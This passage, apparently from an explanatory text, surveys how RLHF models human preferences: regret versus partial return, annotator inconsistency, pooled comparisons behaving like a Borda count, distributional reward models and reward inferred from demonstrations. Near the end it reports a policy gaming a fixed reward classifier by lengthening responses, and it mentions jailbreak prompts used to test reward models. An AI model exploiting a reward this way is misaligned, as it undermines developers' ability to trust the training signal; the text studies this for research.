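The same loss can train robots and game-playing programs, for which annotators compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return, and assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which in a predictable environment is

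$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. A clip has zero regret if every move in it was the best one.

Suppose a van loses 1 for every step it takes and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so with $\beta = 1$ the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

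To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught the values to participants as dollar amounts, then collected 1,812 preferences between clips from 50 people. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could compute what each model predicted, after fitting one scaling factor for each:

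| How people are assumed to judge | Average loss | Typical probability given to the choice people made |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 50% |
| By partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| By regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts these choices better, but neither model predicts them well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good move, which would be less true in a task they don't understand.

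The choice of model also affects what a program learns. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the van's −1 into +1. Under the partial-return model, this changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it makes never arriving the best policy. Knox and colleagues found that programs trained on small sets of the human preferences reached near-optimal play more often with the regret model. With large sets, programs using either model always reached it. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, programs using that model had done worse than random driving.

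This dispute matters less for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models agree when both options start from the same state, have predictable transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the main method of fine-tuning language models with human feedback can be derived from either model. If the conversation continues, the two models could disagree again, since an annotator might prefer a clarifying question for the better answer it makes possible later.

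### How often annotators agree

Annotators don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

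As with the choices between kidney patients, noise around a fixed reward could explain this. If someone has an 80% chance of picking their preferred response each time they see a pair, their answers on two viewings will match for $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. The study was very small, so the true rate could easily be 60% or 75%.

People also disagree with each other, and how often depends on the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of responses, while language models that judged the same kind of pairs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

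The research-report study's model, at 65.7%, may have more room to improve than the paper suggests. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels, but a model could exceed that by always predicting the more popular report instead of copying one expert. It would then match a single expert between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread. It would reach 71% if experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, and 83% if they split 83–17 on every pair.

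The rate at which people agree doesn't show how much their tastes differ. If everyone had the same reward and picked the better response 80% of the time, two people would agree on 68% of pairs, as often as one person judging the same pairs twice would repeat their own choices. To separate differences of taste from inconsistency, researchers need repeated judgements of the same pairs by the same annotators, which most RLHF datasets don't contain.

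### Answers with no opinion behind them

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference. Survey researchers have known of such "non-attitudes" since 1964, when Philip Converse found that some people gave practically random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, and another 32% looked like preferences people had constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because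 it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the percentages don't describe annotations in general.

Random answers alone, like random slips, would mostly make a preference look weaker. If half the annotators prefer A by 0.85 and the other half choose at random, A is chosen 60% of the time and its inferred advantage falls to 0.41.

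Ghafouri and colleagues argue that real inconsistency is not so harmless. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the pooled data towards leniency, which would be a serious problem because extra annotators wouldn't cancel it out. But the scale could produce some of the same pattern, because people whose ratings are near the top have less room to vary. Someone who rates every prompt 100, for example, is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

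One could instead give each annotator their own $\beta$, so that erratic people count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this treats a person with no opinion as someone with a noisy one, although only the second person's answers contain any information about values. With only two possible answers, though, a low $\beta$ would reduce the influence of both people, but it wouldn't correct for someone whose answers depend reliably on the wording of the question.

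### The same 60–40 split

Pooling people's comparisons can make a reward model score the answer that is worse on average higher, even when every annotator knows exactly what they want. Suppose that 60% of people gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 10. Each person picks the answer that is better for them. The comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But the average effect of getting A instead of B is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$.

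Very different groups of annotators would produce the same reward:

| The annotators | Share choosing A | Inferred advantage of A | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gain 0.41 and are Boltzmann-rational | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Half gain 0.85 and are Boltzmann-rational; half are indifferent | 60% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 60% gain 1, 40% lose 10, and nobody errs | 60% | 0.41 | −3.4 |
| 60% gain 10, 40% lose 1, and nobody errs | 60% | 0.41 | 5.6 |

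Here, too, mistakes would help the observer. If the people in the third row were Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, those who gain 1 would pick A only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 would almost never pick it. The share choosing A would fall to 44%, and the reward model would prefer B by 0.25, which is the right direction but still far from 3.4. Someone who loses 10 rejects A about as reliably as someone who loses 100, so the observer can learn almost nothing from comparisons about how large a big loss is.

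Calling −3.4 the correct answer also assumes that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss on a common scale. A developer who rejects that assumption might prefer to count votes, but should choose to do so openly, because Bradley–Terry training counts votes by default, without anyone having discussed it.

### What pooled comparisons measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, their mood, or which of two sets of instructions they had. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US financial aid for low-income students. A chatbot trained on everyone's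 comparisons learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the money.

Pooling is harmless if hidden context adds independent random noise to the value of each answer, and the noise has the same ordinary distribution for every answer. The inferred rewards then rank the answers by their average value. The grants example doesn't meet this condition because income affects the value of one answer much more than the others.

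Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove what the reward model learns in general. Assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally common, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. It then ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option. Suppose that developers add an answer C, which everyone thinks is worse than B:

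| Answer | Rank for 60% of people | Rank for 40% of people | Average chance of beating another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

With only A and B available, A wins. Adding C makes B win, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reward therefore depends on which other answers the developers included. Annotators also have a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win again.

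Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal how answers rank by average value, so no method of processing the comparisons can solve the problem in general. The third and fourth rows of the earlier table show why. The two groups give identical answers, but A harms the first on average and benefits the second.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

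Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should at least show where people disagree. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a spread of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version the spread is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

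where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the possible rewards into steps and learns a probability for each.

They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models didn't know which instruction applied to which comparison. The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one:

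| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution in steps, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, scored near its worst case | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the results of scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution, which gives a low score to a response that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Using the distribution without this cautious scoring made the results slightly worse, so the improvement came from the scoring. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

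Learning a distribution doesn't recover the missing average. In the 60–40 example, a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 fits the comparisons exactly as well as a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10, and both still favour A. A developer can, however, use the method to spot answers that may divide people, and then investigate why.

If the developer can find out who is in which group, a separate reward for each group works better. Giving A to the 60% who like it and B to everyone else produces an average gain of 0.6 over giving everyone B. Developers can also fit a reward to each person, as in the study where people taught a system what they meant by "respectful". But one person supplies few comparisons, and if each answer has a 20% chance of going against the person's usual choice, an average of two in ten will do so. A group reward draws on more data but doesn't capture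 differences within the group.

Researchers who fit a separate reward to each annotator can also mistake different readings of an instruction for different values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. All three could answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal that they read the word differently. A clearer question might have removed the disagreement.

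### Inferring a reward from model answers

Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. Developers normally use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce each example token by token. This is imitation learning, so it produces no reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward from demonstrations with a method related to adversarial IRL.

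Their method describes each response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics, and the length. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses. It uses 44 terms (the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products), so a developer can read the weight of each. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the response is a demonstration. As the model improves, the researchers repeatedly refit the classifier to the model's latest responses.

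Wiliński and colleagues wanted one model to answer the same prompt differently for adults and for children. They used 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and fitted a separate classifier to each half. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared its responses with those of the original version on 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties:

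| Training | Adult audience | Child audience | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here the model learned to prefer each demonstration to a response from the original model.

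The inferred reward added 6.8 percentage points to fine-tuning. It also did much better than maximising two of its own features, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied useful information about how to combine those features. The result was less clear with another small model, Gemma 3. Fine-tuning alone won 50.1% of comparisons with the original model, and adding the inferred reward raised this to 61.8%. Maximising the two features after fine-tuning, however, reached 75.9%.

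Recognising a demonstration is also easier than recognising a good answer. In a separate test with a third model, the classifiers separated demonstrations from the model's responses quite well, but when they picked the best of 16 responses, their choice beat a randomly chosen one only 58.2% of the time. The researchers think this may be because the 16 responses were too similar.

### Longer answers, higher rewards

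Because the weights are named, Wiliński and colleagues could see how a model might exploit the reward. The first classifier gave length a positive weight for both audiences. The researchers tested keeping this classifier fixed while the fine-tuned model trained on its reward.

The model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For the adult audience, this increase in length multiplied the classifier's odds that a response was a demonstration by about ten, not counting interactions between length and other features. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's responses as more likely to be demonstrations than the actual demonstrations.

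Refitting the classifier prevented this. Once the model's responses became longer than the demonstrations, extra length no longer helped to identify a demonstration, and the reward for it fell. The average response ended at about 648 tokens. The researchers also tried removing length from the features:

| Features | Win rate with a fixed classifier | Win rate with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
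| All except length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting made little difference once the length feature was removed, so its main benefit in this experiment was closing one loophole. A developer who noticed the problem beforehand could have solved it almost as well by deleting the feature. Refitting is more useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed, but only if they involve something the features measure.

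Refitting also brings back a weakness of plain adversarial imitation. By the end of training, the classifier could barely distinguish the fine-tuned model's responses from the demonstrations, so using the classifier's final weights to train a different model might give poor results.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the demonstrations, following one set of instructions for adults and another for children. A second language model scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which responses were better. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect the judge's bias towards certain styles or lengths. The experiment shows that the method can recover useful regularities from one model's writing, but it provides little evidence about human inconsistency. Demonstrations from many human writers would bring back the pooling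 problem. If 60% of parents wanted a chatbot to refuse a child's question about weapons and 40% wanted it to explain the dangers, a single reward for "child" would have to fit both.
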